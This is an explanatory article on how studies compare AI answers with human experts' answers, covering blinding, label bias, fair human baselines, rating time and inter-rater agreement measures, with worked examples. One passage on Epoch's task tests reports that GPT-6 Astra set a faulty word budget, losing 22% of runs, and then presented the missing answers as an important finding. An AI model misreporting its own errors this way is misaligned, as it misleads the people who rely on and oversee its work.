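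A study with a small panel should put each source first in exactly half of the pairs and reverse the order for half of the raters. If a computer instead flips a coin for each of 20 pairs, one source or the other will come first in 14 or more of them about 12% of the time.

Researchers also must decide whether to show answers to the same question together. Bologna and colleagues grouped them to spare raters from switching between topics. But a short answer may look worse right after a long one, which could be another reason the physicians' whole answers scored lower.

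### How blinding fails

In *GPT-based chatbot tools are still unreliable*, Bortoli, Fiore and colleagues (2024) had five specialists rate three chatbots' answers about infections around artificial joints. They hid the source of each answer, shuffled the three answers to every question and had the specialists work separately. They also recorded beforehand that two specialists expected ChatGPT 4.0 to do best and three expected no difference. The overall ratings of the chatbots did not differ significantly.

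Agreement among the specialists was low even with blinding (intraclass correlation 0.19). Blinding can keep a name from influencing the ratings, but it doesn't remove differences in what raters consider a complete answer.

Raters may recognise the source of an answer even when its name is hidden. BingChat used GPT-4 but presented its answers differently, so a specialist who had used it might have recognised its style. Language models often write headings, bold phrases and long bulleted lists, while physicians answering in a hurry make typing errors. If a rater knows that one of two answers comes from a model, any of these clues may be enough to tell which one.

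To hide the source of each answer, researchers can convert all the answers to plain text and remove greetings, signatures and phrases such as "as an AI". But losing the layout can make an answer harder to follow, for example when a numbered list of emergency steps becomes a paragraph. Having a model rewrite every answer in one style would hide the source better, but it could also correct the errors that the panel is supposed to find.

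A simple check is to have raters guess the source of each answer after they have judged it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran such a test in the first of three experiments on public trust in medical advice, with 300 participants in total. They reported the study in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), which NEJM AI published in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. Participants read answers from doctors on an online health service and from a language model, and identified the source correctly in 50% to 53% of cases, no better than guessing. They were fairly confident whether they were right or wrong.

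Blinding probably worked there because the answers were short and similar in length, averaging 40 to 47 words. Experts who use chatbots every day might be much better at guessing the source of the long, formatted answers that models often write. If raters guess well, researchers should report it, but they can't simply compare the ratings from right and wrong guesses, since a rater who thinks highly of models may guess "model" because an answer seemed good.

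### What source labels do to ratings

In Shekar and colleagues' second experiment, participants who did not know the source of the answers rated the model's more accurate answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors'. They rated its less accurate answers about the same as the doctors'. The "less accurate" category is broad and includes answers that one reviewing physician called accurate and three called "maybe" accurate. In the third experiment, participants trusted the model's accurate answers more when the researchers said that a doctor had written them. Experts also rated the model's answers higher when they did not know the source.

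In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) measured how labels affect literary judgements. They paired passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small story in many styles, with versions by GPT-4. The 556 participants chose the passage that better matched a given style. They chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with true labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. The text was identical in all three conditions, so the labels caused the 13.7-point difference between true and swapped labels. Queneau's name, which appeared on the label for the human version, may account for some of that difference.

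Labels can also affect whether people notice faults. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), 505 participants judged online comments that contained logical fallacies. Some saw no label, and others read that the author was a person, an AI, or one with help from the other. Participants were more easily taken in by the fallacies, and trusted the comments more, when the label said a person had written them, with or without AI help. This matters more for an expert panel than a shift in literary taste, because a rater who checks an answer less carefully when it is labelled "physician" may miss an error.

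In all three studies, people rated text more favorably when it was labeled as human-written. An unblinded comparison is therefore likely to underrate the model, though a panel of AI enthusiasts might overrate it. True labels make sense when researchers want to know how patients will react to a chatbot that identifies itself as one. They should also run a blinded comparison to separate the quality of the answers from the effect of the label.

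### Time per item

A design is only useful if raters have time to follow it. Bologna and colleagues recorded four minutes per whole answer. At that rate, a physician who scores two answers to each of 40 questions needs a little over five hours. Scoring each sentence separately takes about as long if answers have three sentences, and more than ten hours if they have six. Longer answers will take more time.

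Fast judgements save experts' time but may depend on shortcuts. Yang, Chen and colleagues encouraged the lawyers to spend at most 20 minutes on each evaluation, yet the median comparison took under two minutes. That is little time to read two pieces of legal work, and the researchers acknowledge that the lawyers may have saved time by favouring longer outputs. A minimum time of 20 seconds, like the one Wu and Aji set for crowdworkers, rules out only the most careless judgements. Asking raters to copy out the passage they based their choice on is more useful, as is checking whether the fastest raters choose the longer answer more often than the others.

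## Comparing model answers with human-written answers

The people who write the human answers also need enough time, and studies have given them from three minutes to two hours. A win rate against human answers depends on these writers as much as on the model. A model may easily beat a doctor who types a free reply on a web forum but lose nearly every time to one who researches a colleague's question for an hour, even though both are "physicians".

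### Two groups of physicians

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses* (Ayers et al., 2023), an influential early study, compared physicians' replies to patients' questions on Reddit with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Three evaluators rated ChatGPT's answers higher for both quality and empathy.

The physicians' replies were a weak baseline because they are poor evidence of what physicians would write to their own patients. The physicians were volunteers answering strangers, and their median reply was 52 words long, compared with 211 for ChatGPT. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* adds that the study's evaluators did not assess factual accuracy and had co-written the article. Chatbots have changed so much since then that the result is now mainly of historical interest.

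*Human vs. artificial intelligence* used the same five-point scale as Ayers and colleagues and got the opposite result. The study tested ChatGPT 3.5, in the versions available from May to September 2023, on 70 consecutive queries to a drug information service at Hannover Medical School in Germany. Nearly all the queries came from physicians. The service's own physicians and pharmacists had drafted an answer to each query, and a senior physician had approved it. The paper estimates that an answer typically took the service 30 to 120 minutes.

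The three evaluators preferred the physicians' answers in 97.1%, 98.6% and 100% of cases. These answers were again much shorter, with a median of 77 words against the chatbot's 186.

The better baseline is probably part of the reason, but the questions were also harder. Almost all of them concerned a particular patient, and more than half involved possible drug interactions. The researchers entered the questions as the physicians had written them, in German and with unexplained abbreviations. To measure how much the long preparation mattered, they would have needed a second set of human answers to the same questions, written in a few minutes.

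Blinding also failed. The evaluators, who had written the article themselves, correctly identified 98.6% to 100% of the chatbot's answers. An evaluator who distrusted chatbots could therefore have consistently favoured the physicians' answers. Still, some of the chatbot's errors were bad enough to justify preferring the physicians' answers, such as describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller.

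The evaluators agreed much more about which answer was better than about which answers contained errors. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure read much like kappa, was 0.943 for preference but 0.486 for factual errors. The most experienced evaluator found errors in 17.1% of the physicians' answers, while the other two found them in 5.7% and 7.1%. Their comments show that they sometimes counted an omission as an error, which probably lowered agreement about errors. The high agreement on preference is weak evidence of careful reading, because three people who recognised the physicians' answers and trusted physicians would agree just as well.

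### Professors with three minutes

In a study of law teaching, the human writers had far less time. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, had sixteen professors of contract law answer students' questions and then judge answers without knowing who had written them. The professors came from fourteen US law schools and taught from the same casebook, a textbook built around court decisions. They worked in three stages:

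1. Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind that students ask after class, with a short answer to each. The researchers chose 40 questions, ten in each of four categories: cases and statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical cases and policy.
2. Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had submitted. Two Google systems answered all 40. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other was NotebookLM, which could draw on the casebook.
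3. The professors compared pairs of answers, never including their own, and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They could not declare a tie, but they could flag either answer as harmful to learning.

In one of the hypothetical cases, a person promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race, then withdraws the promise by bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway through. The student asks whether the winner can still claim the prize.

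The professors made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two models. When comparing a model's answer with a colleague's, they preferred the model's 75.33% of the time on average (75.92% for Gemini and 74.75% for NotebookLM). The models' lead was similar in all four categories, and every professor chose the models' answers over colleagues' at least 56% of the time. These results date from August 2025 and cover only the two Google systems, although the researchers later used a language model as the judge to rank newer systems.

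The professors' results varied widely around this average. One professor's answers won 51.15% of their comparisons with the models, and another's won only 2.96%. The study would have reported a near tie if the first professor had written the whole baseline, and a 97% win rate for the models if the second had. Each professor answered only about ten questions, so some of this spread may reflect which questions they got.

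The harm flags varied just as much. On average, 3.53% of the judges who read a model's answer flagged it, compared with 12.06% for a professor's answer. The rates for individual professors ranged from 1.00% to 39.75%, so at least one professor did better than either model. The professor with the highest rate raises the professors' average by about two percentage points. Judges flagged an answer as harmful if it was poor enough to hinder a student's learning, so a curt or confusing answer could get a flag without containing any legal error.

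The professors worked under tighter limits than the models. They were told to spend no more than three minutes on an answer and to avoid research or long thought, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, could work through a problem at length before answering. NotebookLM also had the casebook, though this probably mattered little, since Gemini did slightly better without it. Unfamiliar topics don't explain the result either. The professors marked 14 of their 153 answers as covering material they didn't teach or as needing research, but leaving these out hardly changed the win rates.

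Three minutes is a realistic limit for a quick reply to a student, and Salinas and colleagues limit their claim to short answers of this kind. Their result doesn't show that the models would beat a professor who had twenty minutes and the casebook. The researchers could have tested this by giving the professors more time for a random half of their questions. Written answers also remove one of a teacher's main advantages, being able to ask students what they have misunderstood.

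### Who took part

The researchers invited all 60 professors who had taught from the casebook in the previous four years, and 16 agreed. Of the 16, 38% taught at one of the fourteen top-ranked law schools, compared with 22% of all 60, and 94% had tenure, compared with 83%. By these measures the baseline was, if anything, stronger than average. The volunteers may have differed in other ways, such as their interest in AI, which could have affected how they judged the answers.

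The professors also appear to be authors of the article. It doesn't state this, but it lists sixteen authors from outside Stanford at fourteen institutions, the same numbers as in the panel. Three of them wrote the casebook. Law professors have no obvious motive to make their own profession look bad, and blinding makes it harder to vote for a desired outcome, so this is not a reason to dismiss the result. But the judges knew the study's purpose and were not independent of the people who analysed it.

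It is also unclear how well the blinding worked. The researchers warned the judges that an opening such as "This is a great question!" did not reveal an answer's source, because many professors had written one too. Asking the judges to guess the source of each answer would have been a better safeguard.

Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors' choices reflect a shared professional standard. They calculated a minimum rate at which two judges would agree about the same pair of answers, and found that actual agreement was usually well above it. But under their formula, agreement cannot fall below this minimum however the judges vote, so chance is a better benchmark. If each judge chose at random, with a 75.9% chance of picking Gemini's answer, two judges would agree about 63% of the time (0.759² + 0.241²).

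Actual agreement was about 77% for policy questions, 68% for cases and statutes, and 65% for the other two categories. The professors seem to have shared ideas about what makes a good policy answer, but on doctrine and hypothetical cases they agreed little more than chance would predict. Judges also tended to choose a colleague's answer over a model's more often when other judges rated that colleague highly, which is some further evidence of a common standard.

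### Did the professors choose on style?

Length bias could give the models an unfair advantage, so the researchers set target lengths based on the answers that the professors had submitted with their own questions. They asked the models for 50 to 108 words, the range of the middle half of those answers, and ideally about 90. They allowed up to 155 words, the length of the longest professor's answer, if the question needed it.

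The limits matched the average length but not the spread. The models had to write at least 50 words, while the professors had no minimum, and about a quarter of their first answers had 50 words or fewer. The professors wrote the answers for the comparison later, under the three-minute limit, and these may have been shorter than the first set.

The researchers then tested whether writing style could explain the choices. They measured seven features that a computer can calculate without understanding the text: length, structure, nuance, references to legal authorities, confident tone, readability, and teaching devices such as questions to the student. They used logistic regression to estimate how a difference in each feature changed an answer's odds of winning.

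Length had the strongest association with winning. When one answer was longer by one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, its odds of winning were about 1.9 times as high, which raises an even chance to about 65%. Answers that were easier to read, or that used more teaching devices, won less often. This is surprising in a study of teaching, but it doesn't show that the judges disliked readability itself.

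Salinas and colleagues then used these style features to predict how often each model would win. Across the range of predictions, the models generally won more often than predicted. The researchers conclude that the content of the answers plausibly accounts for the rest of the advantage.

That is a reasonable guess, but the seven features leave out much of what makes writing seem polished. They don't measure clumsy sentences or an awkward order of points, both of which are likely when a person writes an answer in three minutes. The test also doesn't show the size of the remaining advantage. A regression term for whether a model wrote the answer would have given an estimate of the win rate at equal length. To separate content from polish, an editor could tidy the professors' answers without adding legal content, and the judges could compare both versions with the models' answers.

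### Scientists with an hour

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) gave its human writers much more time. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026. The OpenScholar system answers questions about scientific research by searching 45 million papers, drafting an answer with citations, and then criticising and revising the draft.

Twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote answers to 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine, and took about an hour on each. They all had at least three years of research experience and several publications. Sixteen experts, including those twelve, then compared the human answers with answers from three systems. Nobody judged answers to a question they had written. The raters took about five minutes on each pair and could declare a tie. They also rated each answer for qualities such as coverage and usefulness.

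| System | System won | Tie | Human won | System's answers rated useful | Human answers rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 69.7% | 83.6% |
| OpenScholar with a small model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 72.1% | 63.4% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 80.0% | 57.5% |

The May 2024 version of GPT-4o produced both the worst and the best results in the table. Its win rate rose from 32% to 70% when it could search the literature and revise its draft. Without search, it had to cite papers from memory, and in a separate test more than three quarters of the papers it cited did not exist. Whether GPT-4o beat the scientists depended on the tools it had, so a study should describe the model's tools as fully as it describes the human writers.

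The last column shows that, surprisingly, ratings of the human answers varied with the system they were compared against. The human answers came from the same set of 108 questions each time, yet raters found 83.6% of them useful when paired with GPT-4o's answers and only 57.5% when paired with those of the strongest system. Their average score for coverage fell from about 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5. Differences between raters may explain some of this, since only one to three experts judged each pair. A contrast effect is also likely, as an answer may seem less thorough next to a longer one that discusses twice as many papers. Scores for human answers are therefore hard to compare across studies, or even between parts of the same study, when they are paired with different answers.

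The systems' answers were longer than the human ones. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* gives the average lengths in the Nature version as 424 words for the human answers and 706 and 1,447 for the two OpenScholar systems. To test the effect of length, Asai and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten 50 of the strongest system's answers to an average of 333 words. Raters preferred the short versions to the human answers, or called a tie, in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers.

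Length can therefore explain only a small part of the system's lead, unless shortening turned many of its wins into ties. The raters' explanations suggest that coverage mattered more. It was the most common deciding factor, appearing in 29% of the 59 explanations the researchers analysed. One person can read only a few papers in an hour, so a scientist with a whole day might have closed much of the gap.

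### Better than a colleague, or good enough?

A model can beat hurried experts in most comparisons and still produce unacceptable work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tests for this by grading models against the standard it expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a round of tests from October 2026. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), six models each attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Each task had a list of requirements, and a model's score was the share it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

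Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision had it come from an employee. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word budget too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A rater might well have preferred its write-up to a rushed colleague's, especially if the rater had only a few minutes and didn't check the settings.

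A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models still fell short. None of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

These results also have a selection problem. Before publishing the October results, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If Epoch removes the tasks that models can do, it is less surprising that models fail all the rest. Employees can usually revise their work after feedback, so it would also help to know how often their first drafts meet every requirement. Epoch could measure this by grading some of those drafts blind, using the same list.

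The comparison with law professors has no equivalent of Epoch's standard. The harm flags are a weak test of quality, because an answer can be harmless to learning without being good. The researchers could have set a higher standard by also asking judges about every answer, "Would you send this to a student as it stands?" Developers need this information before releasing a tutoring system, because a model could win 75% of its comparisons whether judges would send only half of its answers or nearly all of them.

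Comparing AI with human work can come closer to testing whether the AI meets a standard if the human work has already met that standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which AI systems carry out real freelance projects such as architectural drawings and video animation. Evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the AI succeeds only if its work is at least as good. Matching work of a quality that a client would pay for is better evidence of competence than beating an answer written in three minutes.

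Epoch AI has criticised GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that compares models' work with that of industry experts. GPT-5.2 matched the experts on it, yet the economic effects of AI remained small. This could be because the benchmark omits difficult parts of real jobs, or because companies are slow to adopt tools that work.

### What makes a baseline fair

A baseline is fair if the human answers were written under conditions that match the claim. Giving professors three minutes to write an answer is fair for the claim that a model writes better quick replies than they do, but not for the claim that it understands contract law better. These questions cover the most important conditions.

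Human writers should have as much time to answer as they would in the situation the study is about. If nobody knows how long that is, researchers can set two time limits and randomly assign each question to one of them. The model's lead is more convincing if it wins by the same margin under both limits.

People who write answers for the study should be able to consult the sources they normally use, such as a drug database for a physician. Researchers should also ask whether the writers used a chatbot. If some did, the study is partly comparing model answers with other model answers that a person edited. Experts who use a model can still be a useful baseline, but researchers should count them as a separate source of answers.

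Writers in these studies had different incentives to write good answers. The professors knew that their colleagues would compare their answers with a model's, which gave them some reason to take care. The physicians on Reddit were not writing with such a comparison in mind. Asai and colleagues report paying writers an average of $35 to $40 per person. Their twelve writers each produced about nine answers, spending an hour on each, so this would be very little if it covered all the work, though it may be an hourly rate. Paying a bonus for every answer that passes an independent check would give writers a clearer reason to do their best.

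Writers, raters and the model should all have the same description of the reader, because an answer that is complete for one reader may lack context that another needs. Suppose a ranger at a seaside campsite correctly tells a visitor that one minute at a rolling boil is enough to make water safe. If researchers use that reply as the human answer for a camper in the mountains, raters will mark it down for missing context, although the ranger left out nothing that the visitor needed. The Hannover physicians wrote for other physicians, so their 77-word answers might do badly with a panel of patients.

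Giving the model and the human writers the same minimum and maximum length is fairer than giving them the same average, because it prevents either side from submitting a few very short or very long answers. The limits should depend on what the reader needs. If physicians write 77 words because a busy colleague wants the answer quickly, it makes more sense to hold the model to that length than to have the physicians write 186.

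## Measuring agreement between raters

Even with a fair baseline, a result means little if another expert would reach the opposite verdict on the same answers. Researchers check this by having two or more raters judge the same answers separately and reporting their inter-rater agreement. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers that two raters judge the same way. With three or more raters, researchers usually average it over every pair.

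Percentage agreement is hard to interpret because raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, explain that this chance agreement depends on the number of categories and on how evenly raters use them. Two raters guessing between two equally common labels agree 50% of the time, and with three labels they agree 33%. If there are two labels and both raters give the same one to 95% of the answers, they agree about 90% of the time even when they choose those answers at random.

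### Correcting for chance

Kappa is a family of measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement - expected agreement) / (1 - expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Versions of kappa differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa uses how often each of two raters chose each category. Fleiss' kappa pools the choices of all the raters. Randolph's kappa assumes that every category is equally likely, so chance agreement is one half for two categories and one third for three.

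Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 - observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Alpha can give more weight to larger disagreements, so ratings of 1 and 5 count as more disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. It also works when some raters skip answers. Haldar and Hockenmaier prefer it to the kappas for these reasons.

The intraclass correlation measures agreement between raters who give numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from harsh or lenient raters or random variation. Researchers can calculate it for a single rater or for the average of a panel, and they should say which one they report because the panel figure is normally higher.

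| Measure | Suitable data | How it treats chance |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Categories, any number of raters | No correction |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, two raters | Each rater's own use of the categories |
| Fleiss' kappa | Categories, the same number of ratings for every answer | All raters' use of the categories, pooled |
| Randolph's kappa | Categories, two or more raters | Every category equally likely |
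| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories or ordered scales, with or without gaps | All ratings pooled, with disagreements weighted by size |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Compares variation between answers with total variation |

When every rater judges every answer and the categories have no order, Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha usually have similar values, but Randolph's kappa can be very different.

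### The same 95% agreement, two different kappas

Suppose two raters label two batches of 100 answers each as accurate or inaccurate. They disagree about five answers in each batch.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both say accurate | 94 | 48 |
| Both say inaccurate | 1 | 47 |
| Only the first rater says accurate | 3 | 3 |
| Only the second rater says accurate | 2 | 2 |
| Percentage agreement | 95% | 95% |
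| Cohen's kappa | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In Batch 1, the first rater calls 97 of the 100 answers accurate and the second calls 96 accurate. If they had assigned those labels at random, we would expect both to say "accurate" for 0.97 × 0.96 of the answers and "inaccurate" for 0.03 × 0.04. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.9324. Observed agreement is 0.95, so Cohen's kappa is (0.95 - 0.9324) / (1 - 0.9324), or 0.26.

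In Batch 2, the raters use the two labels about equally often, so expected agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.95 - 0.50) / (1 - 0.50), or 0.90. Randolph's kappa sets expected agreement at 0.50 for both batches, so it is 0.90 in each.

The kappa of 0.26 is an example of the prevalence problem, in which a few disagreements are enough to make Cohen's kappa low because nearly all the answers belong in one category. But it also reflects real disagreement about which answers were inaccurate. The raters agreed on only one of the six answers in Batch 1 that either of them called inaccurate. That is poor agreement if the study is meant to find inaccurate answers, but if it only needs a rough estimate of how many answers are accurate, 97% and 96% are close enough.

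Randolph's kappa doesn't show this difference, so it can't replace the other measures. The best solution is to publish the four counts, so that readers can calculate any of these measures and see whether the raters agreed about the faults.

### Two real cases

Haider, Prabha and colleagues (2025), in *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model*, tested an assistant that answers patients' questions after surgery. Three blinded physicians judged whether each of 250 answers was correct, and all three agreed on 245. Yet Fleiss' kappa was only 0.609, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.182 to 0.860. On a widely used scale, values up to 0.20 are labelled "slight" agreement and values above 0.80 "almost perfect", so the interval extends from "slight" to "almost perfect" agreement.

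A majority of the physicians judged four answers incorrect, and they split two to one on five. Only one breakdown fits these counts and the reported kappa. All three physicians rejected the same two answers, two rejected another two, and only one rejected each of three more. The physicians therefore all agreed on only two of the seven answers that any of them considered wrong.

The confidence interval is wide because there are so few faults that one answer can change the result. If all three physicians had accepted one of the two answers they rejected, kappa would have fallen from 0.61 to 0.49, even though they would have disagreed just as often.

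*MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case. Annotators checked a sample of 60 ambiguous questions, each with clarified versions and a long answer. Average agreement between pairs of annotators was 98.9% both on whether the clarifications resolved the ambiguity and on whether the long answer was sound. But Fleiss' kappa was 0.851 for the clarifications and -0.006 for the long answers.

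These figures fit three ratings per item, although the article describes five annotators. If so, the annotators would have disagreed on one item for each question, and unanimously rejected two of the clarifications but none of the long answers. Those two rejections would account for the whole difference between 0.851 and -0.006.

Park and colleagues attribute the negative value to prevalence and conclude that the annotators didn't really disagree. That is fair, but there were hardly any bad long answers to judge, so the data can't show that the annotators would have agreed about one. The article's main text gives a kappa of 0.95 for what appears to be the same item, so a reader who skips the appendix would miss the problem. To avoid the prevalence problem, researchers can add some answers with known faults to the set and report agreement on those separately.

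### How the design changes the figure

The same raters can appear to agree well or badly depending on how researchers handle ties. Hwang and colleagues had two experts judge each of 600 pairs of research reports, with ties allowed. Agreement was 55.0% when the researchers counted a tie from one expert and a winner from the other as a disagreement. They report that it rises to 82.9% if such cases earn half credit.

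That second figure can't be right as described. Even if all of the remaining 45% of pairs earned half credit, agreement would reach only 77.5%. The researchers may have given full credit by mistake. In that case, 27.9% of the pairs had one tie and one winner, and half credit would bring agreement to about 69%. The rule for ties makes a large difference, so a study should state which rule it used. Krippendorff's alpha offers a compromise if researchers place "tie" between the two possible winners, because a tie against a win then counts as a smaller disagreement than two opposite wins.

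Agreement also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. The experts agreed on 55.3% of pairs when Hwang and colleagues kept only the two best systems, and on 73.1% when they kept the best and the worst. The raters and instructions were the same, so the 18-point gap mostly reflects differences between the systems. A study that compares a strong model with a very weak one will tend to report high agreement, but the same experts may struggle to choose between two strong models.

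Scores clustered near the top of a scale cause a similar problem for alpha and the intraclass correlation. Suppose raters and chance add a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 0.25 to the scores. If differences in the quality of the answers add 0.75, the intraclass correlation is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25), or 0.75. If nearly all the answers are excellent and those differences add only 0.05, the correlation falls to 0.17, even though the raters are just as precise.

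This happened in a small study by Goultiaev Tolstokorov, Mouratidis and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-a-RAG*. Volunteers rated from 1 to 5 whether a reworded sentence carried the same information as the original. They gave nearly every pair a 4 or 5, with an average of 4.69, but Krippendorff's alpha was -0.14. The ratings are reasonable evidence that the rewording generally preserved meaning, but they cannot be used to identify which sentences it damaged.

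High average scores don't explain every low agreement figure, however. In Haider and colleagues' study, completeness had the highest average, 4.83 out of 5, yet its intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.643. The correlations for relevance and for the assistant's consistency across rephrased questions were below 0.40, although their averages were further from the maximum. The researchers attribute the low agreement to the lack of detailed rubrics and the effort of judging several qualities at once, which seems a better explanation here than too little variation in the scores.

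Researchers can also raise agreement by merging categories. Suppose two raters score 100 answers from 1 to 5 with these results:

- Both give a 5 to 40 answers and a 4 to another 25.
- On 25 answers, one gives a 5 and the other a 4.
- Both give a 3 or lower to 5 answers.
- On the last 5, one gives a 4 and the other a 3 or lower.

If scores of 3 or lower count as one category, the raters agree on 70% of the answers and Cohen's kappa is about 0.46. If the researchers also merge 4 and 5 into "acceptable", agreement rises to 95% and kappa to about 0.64, even though the ratings are the same. Merging is sensible when the only decision is whether an answer is acceptable, but researchers should choose the categories before they see the ratings. Merging can also put nearly every answer into one category, which brings back the prevalence problem.

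### What recent panels achieve

The largest recent set of comparisons comes from Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree to compare pairs of long research reports in Chinese and English. At least three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs, and each had to choose a winner. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428 (confidence interval 0.412 to 0.444). In 57.8% of cases, three experts made the same choice, compared with 25% if they had all guessed.

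The comparisons were hard, so these values may seem low for a carefully managed study. The researchers had removed reports with obvious errors and kept the best two for each question, because they wanted pairs that differed in subtle ways. The experts also could not declare a tie.

This result can't be compared directly with the 55.0% agreement that Hwang and colleagues found, because the forced choice raises chance agreement. Chance agreement is about 50% with two options and 33% with three equally common ones. After correcting for chance, 55.0% agreement with three options corresponds to a kappa of about 0.33, compared with 0.43 for the forced choice. The two panels are therefore closer than the raw percentages of 55% and 71% suggest.

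Hwang and colleagues list other evaluations of research systems in which raters agreed on 68% to 84% of comparisons. Those studies compared three or four systems instead of six, which may partly explain the higher figures.

Experts sometimes agree with one another less than crowdworkers do. Haldar and Hockenmaier describe SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries that both groups scored from 1 to 5. Kappa was 0.492 for the crowdworkers. For the experts, it was 0.413 in the first round and 0.713 in the second. A new panel judging similar material for the first time should probably expect a kappa closer to the two lower figures.

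Agreement also differs between criteria. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians' agreement on correctness differed from their agreement on risk disclosure. A single agreement figure for a whole study can therefore hide a criterion on which the raters hardly agree.

### Self-consistency

Raters may also disagree with themselves. Self-consistency, or intra-rater reliability, is how often a rater repeats the same judgement when shown the same answer again. Measuring it helps explain why raters disagree with each other. Suppose two raters have the same standards, but each slips at random on 10% of yes-or-no judgements. Each will match their own earlier judgements 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and they will match each other equally often. If each repeats 98% of their own judgements but they agree with each other on only 82%, random slips can't be the main cause. The raters probably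 know different things or apply different standards.

Few studies collect data on raters' self-consistency. Haldar and Hockenmaier found none for the human ratings in existing benchmarks. Even agreement between different raters often goes unreported. A survey they cite found it in only 18% of 135 papers.

*Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* (Rossettini, Bargeri and colleagues, 2025) tested six chatbots on nine questions about back pain that spreads into the leg. Two trained reviewers classified each answer by whether it recommended a treatment or test strongly, weakly, not at all or unclearly. Kappa was 0.70 to 1.00 between each reviewer's own repeated ratings and 0.54 to 0.85 between the two reviewers.

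The first range, however, reflects the chatbots' consistency as well as the reviewers', so it does not measure self-consistency in the usual sense. Each chatbot answered every question three times, and the researchers compared a reviewer's classifications of the three different answers. If a chatbot changed its advice, a perfectly consistent reviewer would have given different classifications and received a lower kappa. The reviewers also classified the answers in sets of three, which may have encouraged them to give all three the same label.

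Properly checking a rater's consistency takes little extra work. In a study with 40 answers, each rater could judge ten of them again a week or two later, mixed in with new ones and in a different order. If the repeats come too soon, raters may remember their choices and seem more consistent than they are. Ten repeats give only a rough estimate of one rater's consistency, but they are enough to reveal someone who is close to guessing.

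### Error or reasoned disagreement

A low kappa doesn't show whether raters disagreed about the facts, which a reference can settle, or about what they want from an answer.

Agreement in the study by Lv and colleagues varied by subject, as this distinction would predict. Kappa was 0.503 for reports on law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Experts can check more of a legal report against sources than of a report on the arts, where judgments depend more on taste. The pairs of legal reports may also have differed more in quality, so the pattern is suggestive but not conclusive.

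Some disagreements are hard to classify. Haider and colleagues describe the five split decisions in their study as normal variation in clinical judgement. The four answers that the majority rejected were mostly incomplete, and some gave general advice without the warning signs that should send a patient back to the doctor. The researchers judged the potential for harm low. But telling a patient about warning signs after surgery is more than a matter of taste, so a split over such an omission is worth checking against guidelines.

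The researchers settled disagreements between raters by majority vote, which is reasonable for combining preferences but unreliable for establishing facts. If only one of three raters knows the altitude rule, Answer A may pass by two votes to one. It is better to find out why the raters differed after they have all submitted independent ratings, as they would after a practice round. Researchers should still calculate agreement from the original ratings, since revised ones are no longer independent.

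The same uncertainty affects how well a computer could ever predict the panel's choices. Lv and colleagues trained a model to write marking criteria, and scores based on those criteria matched the experts' majority vote in 65.7% of new pairs. They treat the experts' own 71.4% agreement as a practical upper limit. This limit would be correct if the experts were certain about some pairs and chose at random for the others.

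But suppose that every pair is equally hard and each expert independently identifies the better report 83% of the time. Two experts would still agree about 71% of the time. The majority of three would be right about 92% of the time, so a perfect model could match the majority vote in about 92% of cases. Because the agreement rate is the same under both assumptions, we can't tell from it how much of the disagreement is error that a better judge would avoid. Repeated judgements and the experts' written reasons would help to separate that error from other disagreement.

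### High agreement does not prove validity

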